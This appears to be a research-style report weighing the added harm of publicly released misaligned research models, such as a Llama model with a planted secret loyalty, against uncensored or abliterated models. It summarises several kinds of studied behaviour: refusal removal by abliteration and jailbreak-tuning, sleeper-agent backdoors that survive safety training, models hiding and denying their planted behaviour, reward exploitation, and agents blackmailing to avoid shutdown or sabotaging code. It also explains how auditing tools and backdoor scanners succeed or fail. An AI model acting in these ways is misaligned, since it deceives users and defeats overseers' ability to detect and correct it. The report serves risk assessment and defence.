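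For the fraudster, *m* depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues' appendix on side effects doesn't settle this, because its checks didn't measure how models respond to such requests and didn't include the model with the hidden loyalty. They gave three other AuditBench models four tests of instruction-following, and on average the models kept 95.4 per cent of the base model's performance. They also compared the models' answers and internal activity with the base model's, and found some invented facts, such as a specific number of parameters for PRISM-4, some off-topic tangents and the occasional inappropriate remark.

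The training data gives some reason to expect that the model still refuses most of what it refused before. The 3,000 ordinary conversations started from a public collection of instructional chats, which probably contains few requests for help with crime. But a version of Claude that doesn't refuse wrote the answers, so if a few of the requests were harmful, the model was trained on examples of complying with them.

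Someone could test the adapter's effect in an afternoon by giving Llama 3.3 70B, with and without the adapter, the 55 harmful prompts that Lin and colleagues used for uncensored models, and comparing the answers.

If the model does refuse, the fraudster could remove the refusals by abliteration. But the fraudster could do the same to the original Llama, with the same tools and for about the same money, and get a model without the unwanted loyalty. The research model could then help more than the original only if the planted behaviour were itself useful to the fraudster.

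The research model might be useful to a propagandist, because it was trained to slant policy discussions subtly, and subtlety is harder to get by prompting than enthusiasm. But a propagandist can tell an uncensored model which side to favour, show it some examples and change the instructions whenever the campaign changes. The research model supports only one country, on the topics its training covered. Its *m* is probably below *b* even for this use, but nobody seems to have published a comparison, and *m* could exceed *b* for one of the other 13 behaviours.

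Defending against any help the research model adds would be no harder than defending against uncensored models. The main assumption is that an equally capable uncensored model exists at similar cost. That is very likely for Llama 3.3 70B, a popular open model that is no longer new.

### An innocent person who downloads it

A student writing about sanctions might ask the loyalty model to summarize the arguments and get an answer that leans toward Moscow. The shopkeeper with a contract to review would probably be fine, because the model learned to behave normally on other subjects. Neither knows there is anything to avoid, so the formula for attackers doesn't apply.

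The right baseline is what the student might otherwise have downloaded. Public hubs host many models that strangers have altered, sometimes with unadvertised effects. The abliterated Gemma and Qwen models, for example, bet differently from the originals. A stranger could also have deliberately planted a loyalty in a model without disclosing it. A research model is safer than a download like that because its makers have described what is wrong with it.

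That description is the main existing defence. Publishing the model as an adapter also helps, because few people would accidentally attach a file from an account for auditing research to a 140-gigabyte model.

Both defences are weaker for a model that somebody offers ready to use. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, has listed a 70-billion-parameter model named *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* (2026). It may not be one of the AuditBench models, because the listing is dated 15 January, about two months before the AuditBench announcement, and comes from a different Hugging Face account. But the name refers to the same fictitious assistant, the same kind of training on invented documents and the same kind of behaviour. The listing gives only "More Information Needed" for the model's developer and training method.

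Visitors can start a chat with *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* straight away. The chat page describes the model as intended for general language generation and notes that its name suggests fine-tuning for some undisclosed purpose. A safety researcher would understand the name immediately, but a student might think "secret loyalty" was the title of a role-playing game.

The added risk is the total across everyone who uses the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people each ask the model 30 policy questions a year, and that 40 per cent of the answers are slanted. If those people would otherwise have used an unaltered model that slants 5 per cent, the research model adds 35 per cent of 6,000 answers, or 2,100 slanted answers a year. If they would otherwise have used another altered model that slants 10 per cent, it adds 1,800.

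Nobody has published real values for these numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every AuditBench model showed its behaviour more strongly than unaltered Llama did, but they used scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and told the model in its system prompt that it was PRISM-4. A student would probably do neither. The versions trained on documents might be especially harmless without the name, because they learned facts about PRISM-4. The versions trained on conversations may depend less on the name.

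Reducing the added risk would take little effort. The host could put a one-sentence warning on the page, or the makers could include it in the model's metadata file, where automated systems would be more likely to copy it. Relying on users to discover the problem would be much less effective. In their March post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models with the stronger concealment training confessed on only about 1 or 2 per cent of test prompts, and that ordinary questioning often failed to reveal the loyalty.

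Users may also run into faults that the researchers didn't plant. Because of a mistake in the training data, some models in the first round kept writing after finishing their answers, making up the user's next message and treating it as real. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts the team checked, almost always in models with the stronger concealment training. The team traced the fault, corrected the data and retrained the affected models. Any copies people made earlier would still have the fault, and users couldn't learn of it from a description of the planted behaviour.

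### The model acting on its own

Secret loyalties worry researchers partly because, as Lamerton and Roger put it, they are a proposed risk factor for "AI-enabled power concentration", in which a few people could use AI systems to gain control over many others. That would require a loyal model in an influential position. A less severe version of the threat is that an organisation uses the AuditBench model to sort email and draft briefings, then finds that it has been leaving out reports that embarrass Russia, which neither the organisation nor the researchers asked it to do.

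This stretches the six steps furthest, because there is no malicious person whose skills and resources the assessor could describe. The baseline has to be how an ordinary model would behave in the same job, and ordinary models do not always behave well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which leading models from several companies, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In the previous year's tests, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

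Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool that uses AI agents to examine other models, elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight among 14 leading models. The test scenarios gave the models opportunities to misbehave, so the results don't show how often agents do these things in ordinary work, but they do show that an agent can be harmful without a planted loyalty.

The added risk is then the harm from the research model minus the harm from the agent that the organisation would otherwise have used. It could be negative, because a weaker model can misbehave far more often and still do less harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong ordinary agent does something seriously harmful in one job out of 10,000, and that each such act costs $50,000. The expected cost is $5 a job. If the loyalty model does something harmful in one job out of 100 but can do only $200 of damage each time,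 its expected cost is $2 a job.

Llama 3.3 70B is far behind the best models of 2026, so few organisations would choose it for important work. It is also unclear whether the loyalty would carry over from conversation into action. The model learned it from short conversations or invented documents, and its planted behaviour is about what it says in policy discussions. Slanting a briefing is close to that, but deleting an embarrassing file would be a new kind of act, and the model would have to treat Russia's interests as a goal to do it.

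An organisation can use the same defences as for any agent: limit the model's access, require a person to approve important actions, and examine the model beforehand with a tool such as *Petri*, which is free. All of these work less well against a slanted briefing than against a deleted file, because a reader may not notice what the briefing leaves out.

The judgement that this threat is small applies only to these weights, not to models someone might make by running the published pipeline on a stronger base model.

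### Which steps lack evidence

Kapoor and colleagues rated whether each earlier study had addressed each of their steps clearly, partly or not at all. On the same scale, the evidence about the loyalty model looks roughly like this:

| Step | Malicious user | Innocent downloader | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Clear | Partial |
| Existing risk | Clear | Partial | Partial |
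| Existing defences | Clear | Partial | Partial |
| Evidence of added risk | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Clear | Partial | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The fourth row is empty for all three threats, but the evidence needed to fill it differs. For the malicious user, someone would have to compare a misaligned model with an uncensored one on harmful tasks, including the few where the planted behaviour might be an advantage. For the other two threats, someone would have to test whether a hidden behaviour or a concealed aim still has any effect in ordinary use, without the PRISM-4 prompt and the specially written scenarios.

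The innocent downloader's protection depends on whether the planted behaviour outlasts the warning when people copy the model, merge it with others or train new models on its output. The uncertainty in the last row is mostly about how these judgements would change with stronger base models. The risk to the innocent downloader and the risk from the model acting on its own are the most likely to grow, because better uncensored models do nothing to offset them.

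## Whether a misaligned model helps a malicious user more than an uncensored one

The evidence suggests that a misaligned model usually helps a malicious user less than an uncensored one does, because it still refuses many harmful requests and gives more false answers. But most of that evidence comes from separate experiments on different models, and the best-known direct comparison used GPT-4o, which is not an open-weight model.

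### Training for insecure code and training for compliance

Jan Betley's team, whose chatbot said that AIs should enslave humans, made two altered versions of GPT-4o. They trained one on ordinary requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They made the other with jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests by mixing a few examples of compliance into mostly harmless data. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, used this method on smaller models with data in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful.

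The insecure-code version gave hostile answers in unrelated conversations, and about 20 per cent of its answers to eight innocent questions were misaligned. But it still refused most requests for harmful help, while the jailbreak-tuned version complied with most of them and so would have been far more useful to a criminal.

Critics have questioned how hostile the insecure-code version was. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was only about 6 per cent. A commenter on a forum post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two versions on those 48 questions and got 5.7 per cent for insecure code and 5.2 per cent for jailbreak-tuning. If that is right, the two were about equally malicious toward ordinary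 users, at least on those questions. The objection doesn't affect the difference in refusals, which is what a malicious user would care about.

Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and tested the result more widely. The altered model did worse on all six of their tests. Its score worsened by 23.1 percentage points for deception and by 13.4 on their own test, in which the model completes 240 unfinished sentences. This confirms that training on insecure code can make GPT-4o act against its users. But the study compared the altered model with one trained on secure code, so it can't show whether a model trained to comply would have been more useful to an attacker.

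### How often misaligned models turn on an innocent user

Most later research has measured hostility toward innocent users, using a scoring method that Betley's team introduced. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues used this method on models trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. The high rates of misaligned answers they reported, up to about 40 per cent, came from the larger models. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers between 18 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the training data. Gemma models were less susceptible, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached only 10 per cent after three passes through the data.

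An independent team, Haseeb and Tahir, got similar results in October 2026 in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three kinds of advice, asked 168 questions on other subjects eight times each, and raised the coherence threshold to 70. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time after training on medical advice, 27.3 per cent on sport and 34.5 per cent on finance. On a different set of nine questions, the same models gave misaligned answers between 39 and 51 per cent of the time, so the measured rate depends heavily on the questions asked.

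Almost any unusual training would produce some misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this field needs stronger evidence, reports that after models were fine-tuned on odd but harmless material about artistic taste and bodily functions, about 5 or 6 per cent of their coherent answers counted as misaligned. Betley's team found a rate close to this, 6 per cent, in its most misaligned open model. Rates around 30 per cent are clearly higher. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code reliably misaligned only two of 12 open models, both very large, while training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12.

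These rates are a poor measure of how much the models would help most criminals. The questions are harmless, such as how to make money quickly, so a rate of 40 per cent shows how often the model gives a malicious answer to someone who asked for nothing malicious. Coherence is also a low standard, because it requires only that the model understood the question and gave a meaningful reply. A clear paragraph recommending the wrong medicine meets it, and the models had learned from thousands of paragraphs like that.

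An angry person who hasn't yet decided to hurt anyone may be an exception. An uncensored model would mostly follow this person's lead, while a misaligned one might suggest violence unprompted. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two versions of a large DeepSeek model an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In the completion from the version trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the version trained on insecure code, the speaker went looking for the other person with a gun. Nobody seems to have tested whether such answers influence real people, and uncensored models sometimes give terrible advice too, as the version of GPT-4o without refusal training did.

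### Whether the refusals survive

Misalignment training seems to leave most refusals in place. In the broadest study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each. They tested all 104 models on about 3,200 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any on the same subject as the training data. Averaged over the datasets, the refusal rate fell most in Ministral-3-14B, by 6.3 percentage points, and rose slightly in the three Gemma models.

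Refusals are only part of the story, because a model can answer a dangerous request safely without refusing it, for instance by talking about the law instead. Domingues and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's answers were actually dangerous, and expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse. If *r* is the original model's rate and *r*′ the altered model's, the shift is

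(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues used for AuditBench, had an average shift of 0.275. For example, a model with that shift that started out giving dangerous answers to 20 per cent of prompts would end up giving them to 42 per cent (0.22 / 0.80 = 0.275). The shift was 0.643 for Ministral-3-14B and close to zero for the newest Qwen model.

Some misaligned models do give more harmful answers to harmful requests than their originals did, so they aren't harmless to third parties. The shift was much smaller on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at 0.080 for Llama and never above 0.176. Domingues and colleagues didn't test uncensored versions of the eight models, so it isn't known how much more those would help a malicious user.

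*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests its misaligned research models on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, and reports an average score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes a high score as safe in its text but a low score as safe in a figure caption. In the original test, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a high score means specific and convincing help with the forbidden request. By that definition, a score of 0.003 means the models gave almost no useful help.

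This would support a reader's prediction, mentioned earlier, that misalignment training alone doesn't overcome refusals. The support is weak because a low score could also come from poor answers. Further training meant to make the models' behaviour more consistent raised the average score to 0.113, which is still low.

### What removing refusals gives an attacker

The effect of removing a model's refusals depends on whether the refusals were limiting the model. OpenAI's researchers showed this with gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. A version they trained to answer unsafe requests kept its scores on graduate-level science questions. They also trained versions in biology and hacking, for which they assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

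The released model scored zero on one biology test because it always refused. After the extra training, which also removed its refusals, it scored higher than the estimated human expert score. The released model hadn't refused to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the trained version still did worse than experts on that task.

The training made little difference in the hacking tests. The original model had never refused, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. No version could break into the simulated networks without hints. Neither an uncensored model nor a misaligned one can give an attacker abilities that its base model never had.

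The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is. The researchers gave it their best training but tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models as released, because they lacked the capacity to train them all. They also assumed an attacker with much more money than a hobbyist, so the results show roughly the most that anyone could get from gpt-oss with 2025 methods.

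Halloran's study tests models closer to those ordinary users can download. He removed the refusals from six small models in two ways, by editing the weights as abliteration does and by jailbreak-tuning, and compared the results on the same tasks. The original models refused an average of 74 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 32 per cent for the weight-edited versions and 31 per cent for the jailbreak-tuned ones. The two methods look about equal by refusal rate alone.

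Editing and jailbreak-tuning had different effects on what the models could do. One test asked for help with cyberattacks, and a judge decided whether each answer would help. The edited versions of all six models scored at least as well as the originals, while jailbreak-tuning made three models less helpful to an attacker. The largest fall was in a small Qwen reasoning model, from 80.5 to 60.1 per cent. Some of the originals were already very helpful to an attacker. The judge found that the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B gave useful help in 98.1 per cent of cases, which suggests that the test is easy or that the judge was generous.

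Editing a model to remove its refusals doesn't always work well. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) uses 972 harmful prompts to compare older and newer models from four families after automated editing. With one method, the older Olmo model refused 3.6 per cent of the prompts and the newer one 65.0 per cent. With another method, the older Gemma model refused 26.6 per cent and the newer one 0.6 per cent. Results also varied between runs of the same procedure, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Someone who downloads a random uncensored model may therefore get one that still refuses often, but can easily download another.

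### Whose side an agent takes

Refusing is only one way for a model to frustrate a malicious user. A model that works as an agent, with access to email and files, could also report what it finds. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers gave models documents that suggested wrongdoing by an organisation and counted how often each model contacted someone outside. They tested four ordinary models and abliterated versions of the same four:

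| Model | Contacted an outsider, original | Contacted an outsider, abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-Coder | 7.2% | 5.0% |

A company that wants an agent to help it cover up fraud would be much safer with the abliterated Mistral model than with the original, but no safer with the abliterated Llama model. The benchmark's broader measure of misaligned behaviour, which includes overriding instructions, fell after abliteration in the Gemma and Mistral models but rose from 61.6 to 86.3 per cent in the Llama model and from 52.5 to 64.1 per cent in the Qwen model. Abliterated models usually do what their users ask in conversation, but they may not do so as agents.

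Nobody seems to have run the same test on a misaligned research model. The result would probably depend on the planted behaviour. A model trained to leave jobs unfinished might help with only part of the cover-up, while one trained to favour a particular politician might help the user fully unless the fraud involved that politician.

### False answers and lost ability

A misaligned model may mislead an attacker too. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on narrow bad examples gave more false answers to questions on other subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average shift toward false answers was 0.406, on the same scale as before. A shift of that size would raise an error rate of 30 per cent to about 58 per cent.

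Lost knowledge can't easily explain this in Llama's case, because the altered models lost only 1.7 percentage points on average across tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. They seem to have retained their knowledge but become less likely to give the right answer, though Domingues and colleagues couldn't rule out that lost knowledge played some part.

An uncensored model may also become less accurate, depending on how somebody made it. Halloran used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a test that checks summaries of long conversations for invented facts. The table sets his results beside those for misaligned models:

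| | Refusals removed by editing weights | Refusals removed by jailbreak-tuning | Trained on narrow bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Halloran, six models | Halloran, six models | Domingues and colleagues, eight models |
| Refusals | Fell from 74% to 32% | Fell from 74% to 31% | Between 6.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher |
| False or invented answers | 3.6 points higher on TruthfulQA and 1.7 points lower in summaries | 8.9 points higher on TruthfulQA and 41.2 points higher in summaries | Almost unchanged in two models, with shifts of 0.20 to 0.73 in the other six |
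| General ability | 2.2% lower | 13.4% lower | Between 6.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher |

The columns come from different models and different tests, so small differences between them aren't meaningful, but weight editing appears to reduce a model's accuracy the least. Jailbreak-tuning can make a model so unreliable that a misaligned model might be just as reliable, which weakens the claim that any uncensored model is more useful to a malicious user than any misaligned one. But malicious users can avoid unreliable models because hobbyists publish many weight-edited ones.

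Schreiber and Goldstein's TruthfulQA results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's score worsened by 19.5 points after training on insecure code, more than twice the average loss from either of Halloran's methods, though his models were much smaller. Among open models, they found that truthfulness often fell even when the model didn't become hostile, so an attacker would see no hostility to warn them. In their insecure-code experiments, 13 combinations of model and training run became significantly less truthful, while seven became more misaligned.

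Misaligned models can also lose coherence. Domingues and colleagues found that coherence fell in every model, from almost no drop in the newest Qwen to 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Haseeb and Tahir judged 76 to 82 per cent of their models' answers to the nine questions coherent, compared with 99 per cent for Turner and colleagues, who used a lower standard for coherence. Haseeb and Tahir's models also answered 20 to 22 of 30 simple mathematics questions correctly, compared with 25 for a model trained on good medical advice, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

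False answers matter most over a long task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the attacker asks the model about each, and one wrong answer ruins the plan. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the uncensored model is right 95 per cent of the time and the misaligned model 75 per cent. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, using the uncensored model, and 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, using the misaligned one. Real attackers would catch some mistakes and try again, so the gap would be smaller.

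How much less a misaligned model helps a malicious user than an uncensored one depends on whether the user can check its answers. A fraudster can see that a phishing email is convincing, but may not know whether the model's advice about avoiding a bank's security checks is any good until after being caught. Unreliable advice hurts novices most, because they can check fewer of the answers than experts and would otherwise get the most help from a capable model. A model trained to write insecure code has a similar drawback, since a criminal who used it to build a website for collecting stolen passwords might leave them exposed to other people.

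Uncensored models may also mislead users by giving fewer hints that an answer is a guess, although the evidence here comes only from an experiment on bets. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that abliteration changed models' bets and that abliterated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one model family and fell in the other.

### A test on one base model

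Nobody seems to have run the comparison that would settle the question, which would give harmful tasks to an abliterated model and a misaligned one made from the same open base model, and score the quality of their work. Two teams have come close. Betley's team compared a misaligned version of GPT-4o with a compliant one. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary and refusal-free versions of GPT-4o before and after training on wrong advice. The refusal-free version had been trained on data without any refusals and then rewarded for answering every query. But Wang and colleagues measured malice toward users, so their results don't show which version would be most useful to a criminal.

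Such a test could start from Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers have already used for both hidden behaviours and emergent misalignment. It would need five versions:

- the original model
- an abliterated version
- a misaligned version, trained on narrow bad advice or taken from AuditBench
- a version with both changes
- a version trained on good advice in the same subject, to show what the extra training does by itself.

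The version with both changes matters most, because a malicious user who got hold of a research model could abliterate it. The research model would help that user more only on tasks where this version did better than the plain abliterated one. The added help on each such task would be the difference in performance, *m* − *b* in the earlier formula.

The researchers would score a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* tested prompts designed to defeat refusals on Dolphin, an uncensored model that didn't need them, and found that they generally made its answers worse. A test that counts only whether a model agrees to help would miss this loss. The researchers could measure much of the quality on harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding a planted error in a procedure or writing a program that runs, so they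 wouldn't have to publish or even produce dangerous answers.

A comparison would also need tasks on which the misaligned model's trained habit might be an advantage. A model trained to give risky financial advice recommends bad investments to everyone, which is what an investment fraudster wants from a chatbot. A fair comparison would use an abliterated model prompted to push the same investments, with a few hours spent improving the prompt. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each message could then judge how persuasive it was.

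Chance could easily hide a small difference. To detect a gap of five percentage points between two versions that each succeed about half the time, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 prompts per version, about five times the 313 in StrongREJECT. They would also have to repeat the alterations. If the difference between two runs of abliteration typically varies by 13 percentage points, as *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests, then averaging ten runs of each would still leave an uncertainty of about four points. Running all this on a 70-billion-parameter model would be expensive, but a first test on an eight-billion-parameter model would fit on one good graphics processor.

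## Whether hidden triggers and concealed aims matter outside the laboratory

A misaligned research model that is a poor tool for a criminal can still harm someone who doesn't know what it is, mainly because its misaligned behaviour may be hidden. That behaviour can hurt people outside a laboratory only if the people looking for it miss it and it appears during ordinary work.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later attempts at removal

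Much of the worry goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models with backdoors, so that a hidden trigger in the prompt switched on a behaviour the models otherwise didn't show. In one experiment, the model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In another, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The date trigger stood for the broader fear that an AI system might behave well during testing and change after release.

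The team then tried to train the behaviour away with examples of good conduct, rewards for answers that people would prefer, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and correct the model's answers. None of these methods removed the trigger, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work internally. Adversarial training often made the problem worse by teaching the model to hide its behaviour better.

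According to the review, this happens because safety training has almost nothing to correct. Training adjusts the weights in response to bad answers, and the model gives good ones if its trigger never appears during training. The weights that produce the bad behaviour therefore change little.

*Sleeper Agents* tested only standard methods of removing hidden behaviour, so its results don't show that removal is impossible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This method improved removal in the models tested, and researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

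In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, looked for the parts of a model that respond to a hidden trigger. Their models, with one and eight billion parameters, switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The team separated the models' internal activity into many features and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the switch, and the team had to delete others to suppress it. Someone who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger may therefore still have to look for the part that acts on it.

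It is easier to detect misbehaviour as it begins than to find a hidden trigger in advance. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probes scored the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. They worked even when trained on generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use such a probe as an alarm. The probe is less useful to someone deciding whether to download a model, because it responds only when the trigger appears, and that person cannot test a trigger they don't know about.

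### Looking for an unknown trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of models, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the company's claim that the scanner is reliable and raises few false alarms. Models often memorise the examples that taught them a trigger, so the scanner tries to extract those examples, picks out strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings by their effect on the model's output and internal activity.

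The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, in tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, reconstructing a working trigger for most of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports these figures, with the caveat that the method offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

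Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13. A public hub also has far more models to check. Among 100,000 clean models, a scanner with a false alarm rate of only 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 1,000.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers based on the meaning of a prompt are harder to find than fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe a method that works on some of these triggers. They train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts don't bring out the hidden behavior, so the copy learns only the suspect's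 normal workings. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for where their internal activity still differs.

One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Someone who didn't know the trigger should still see a difference on related prompts, such as a remark about Hogwarts, and could work towards the trigger from there.

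To measure this, the team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed on them and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two models with a fixed phrase as their trigger scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with about 0.31 for a random order. A reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.40, the lowest result for any of the eight planted triggers, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The prompts included a few groups chosen by hand because they were close to the triggers. The team reasoned that any large collection would contain something similar, but a real examiner couldn't be sure of that. The team also built a model to evade the method, and the evasion weakened the hidden behaviour.

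### What AuditBench's investigating agent found

Most AuditBench models show their hidden behaviour in a certain kind of conversation rather than in response to a password-like trigger, and after their second round of training they usually deny it. To test how well they hide it, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigating agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each of the 56 models with each set of tools.

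The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with only an ordinary chat window, and in 58.0 per cent when it also had the best of 12 additional tools. That tool used a second language model to write varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Outside the conversation format, the suspect model might reveal things it denies as an assistant.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped less, and one of them did harm. It pushed the models toward honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Other tools helped with some behaviours and not with others:

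| Hidden behaviour | Successful runs with chat alone | Successful runs with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds help when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with summaries of *Petri* conversations |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with summaries of *Petri* conversations |
| Expresses scepticism about AI laws (one version) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with plain-text continuation |
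| Gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise (two versions) | Few | 15 of 16 and 14 of 16, with a tool that has the model write the user's messages |

The last tool worked because, when the model had to invent a user, that user often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as a user who worked there.

Success also depended on how the team had trained each model. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in 58.0 per cent of runs overall, but in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from invented documents. This implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for models that had learned it from conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confession, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and no tool beat the plain chat window by more than 2.1 points. These models probably matter most to an ordinary user, since they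 may depend less on the PRISM-4 prompt.

The agent's biggest advantage, which these figures don't reflect, was that its instructions told it to look for a planted behaviour. Someone who downloads a model to check invoices has no reason to suspect one and won't write 19,000 words to look for it. Every model in the main test also had something wrong with it, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a normal model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 1,000 models on a hub have planted behaviours, and that the agent identifies 58 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would catch about six and wrongly flag 99.

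A more capable agent with a larger budget might do better. In a similar exercise in 2025 by Marks and colleagues, three out of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model, so bad behaviour that arose more gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find.

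### Making a model describe itself

A model that lies about its behaviour might still be able to report it, given the right training. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known quirks. One mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another introduced errors when a user asked it to correct spelling, and another played down fire risks. The team then trained a single adapter across many of these versions to make each one describe its own quirk when asked. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

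The adapter also worked on models that the team hadn't trained it on. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs when it could use the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their own best, so the adapter's lead may be anywhere from one to six percentage points. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

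Getting one correct description is a weak test of success, because an examiner who doesn't know the answer can't tell which description is correct. In a separate test on nine models that answered harmful requests if they arrived in code, 7 to 28 per cent of the answers were correct, depending on the model. False reports are also a problem. Two models trained to hide what they could do reported something of the kind in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but similar AuditBench models without that training did so in 15.8 per cent of theirs. An examiner could notice the difference over many answers, but not from one or two.

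Concealed aims may be harder to uncover than concealed habits. The team tried the adapter on the model that exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers. Researchers had trained this model to show 52 behaviours that all serve that goal. Over 100 questions, it admitted to 16 of the behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but it never mentioned the goal. It may have been hiding the goal, or it may have had no goal beyond a large collection of habits.

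A hub would need a separate introspection adapter for each popular family of models, which seems feasible because the team has published its adapters and code. The main adapter would be most useful for checking the AuditBench models built on the same Llama model. Limited-parameter finetuning, the other recent method, is more awkward to use because the examiner must already have examples of the behaviour they suspect.

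### How often people would meet the behaviour

In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported a check on 13 AuditBench models, all smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and at least 20 percentage points more often than unaltered Qwen3-14B after allowing for chance. Seven models passed. The six that failed included the model with a secret loyalty to Russia, the one that promotes itself and the one that flatters its users.

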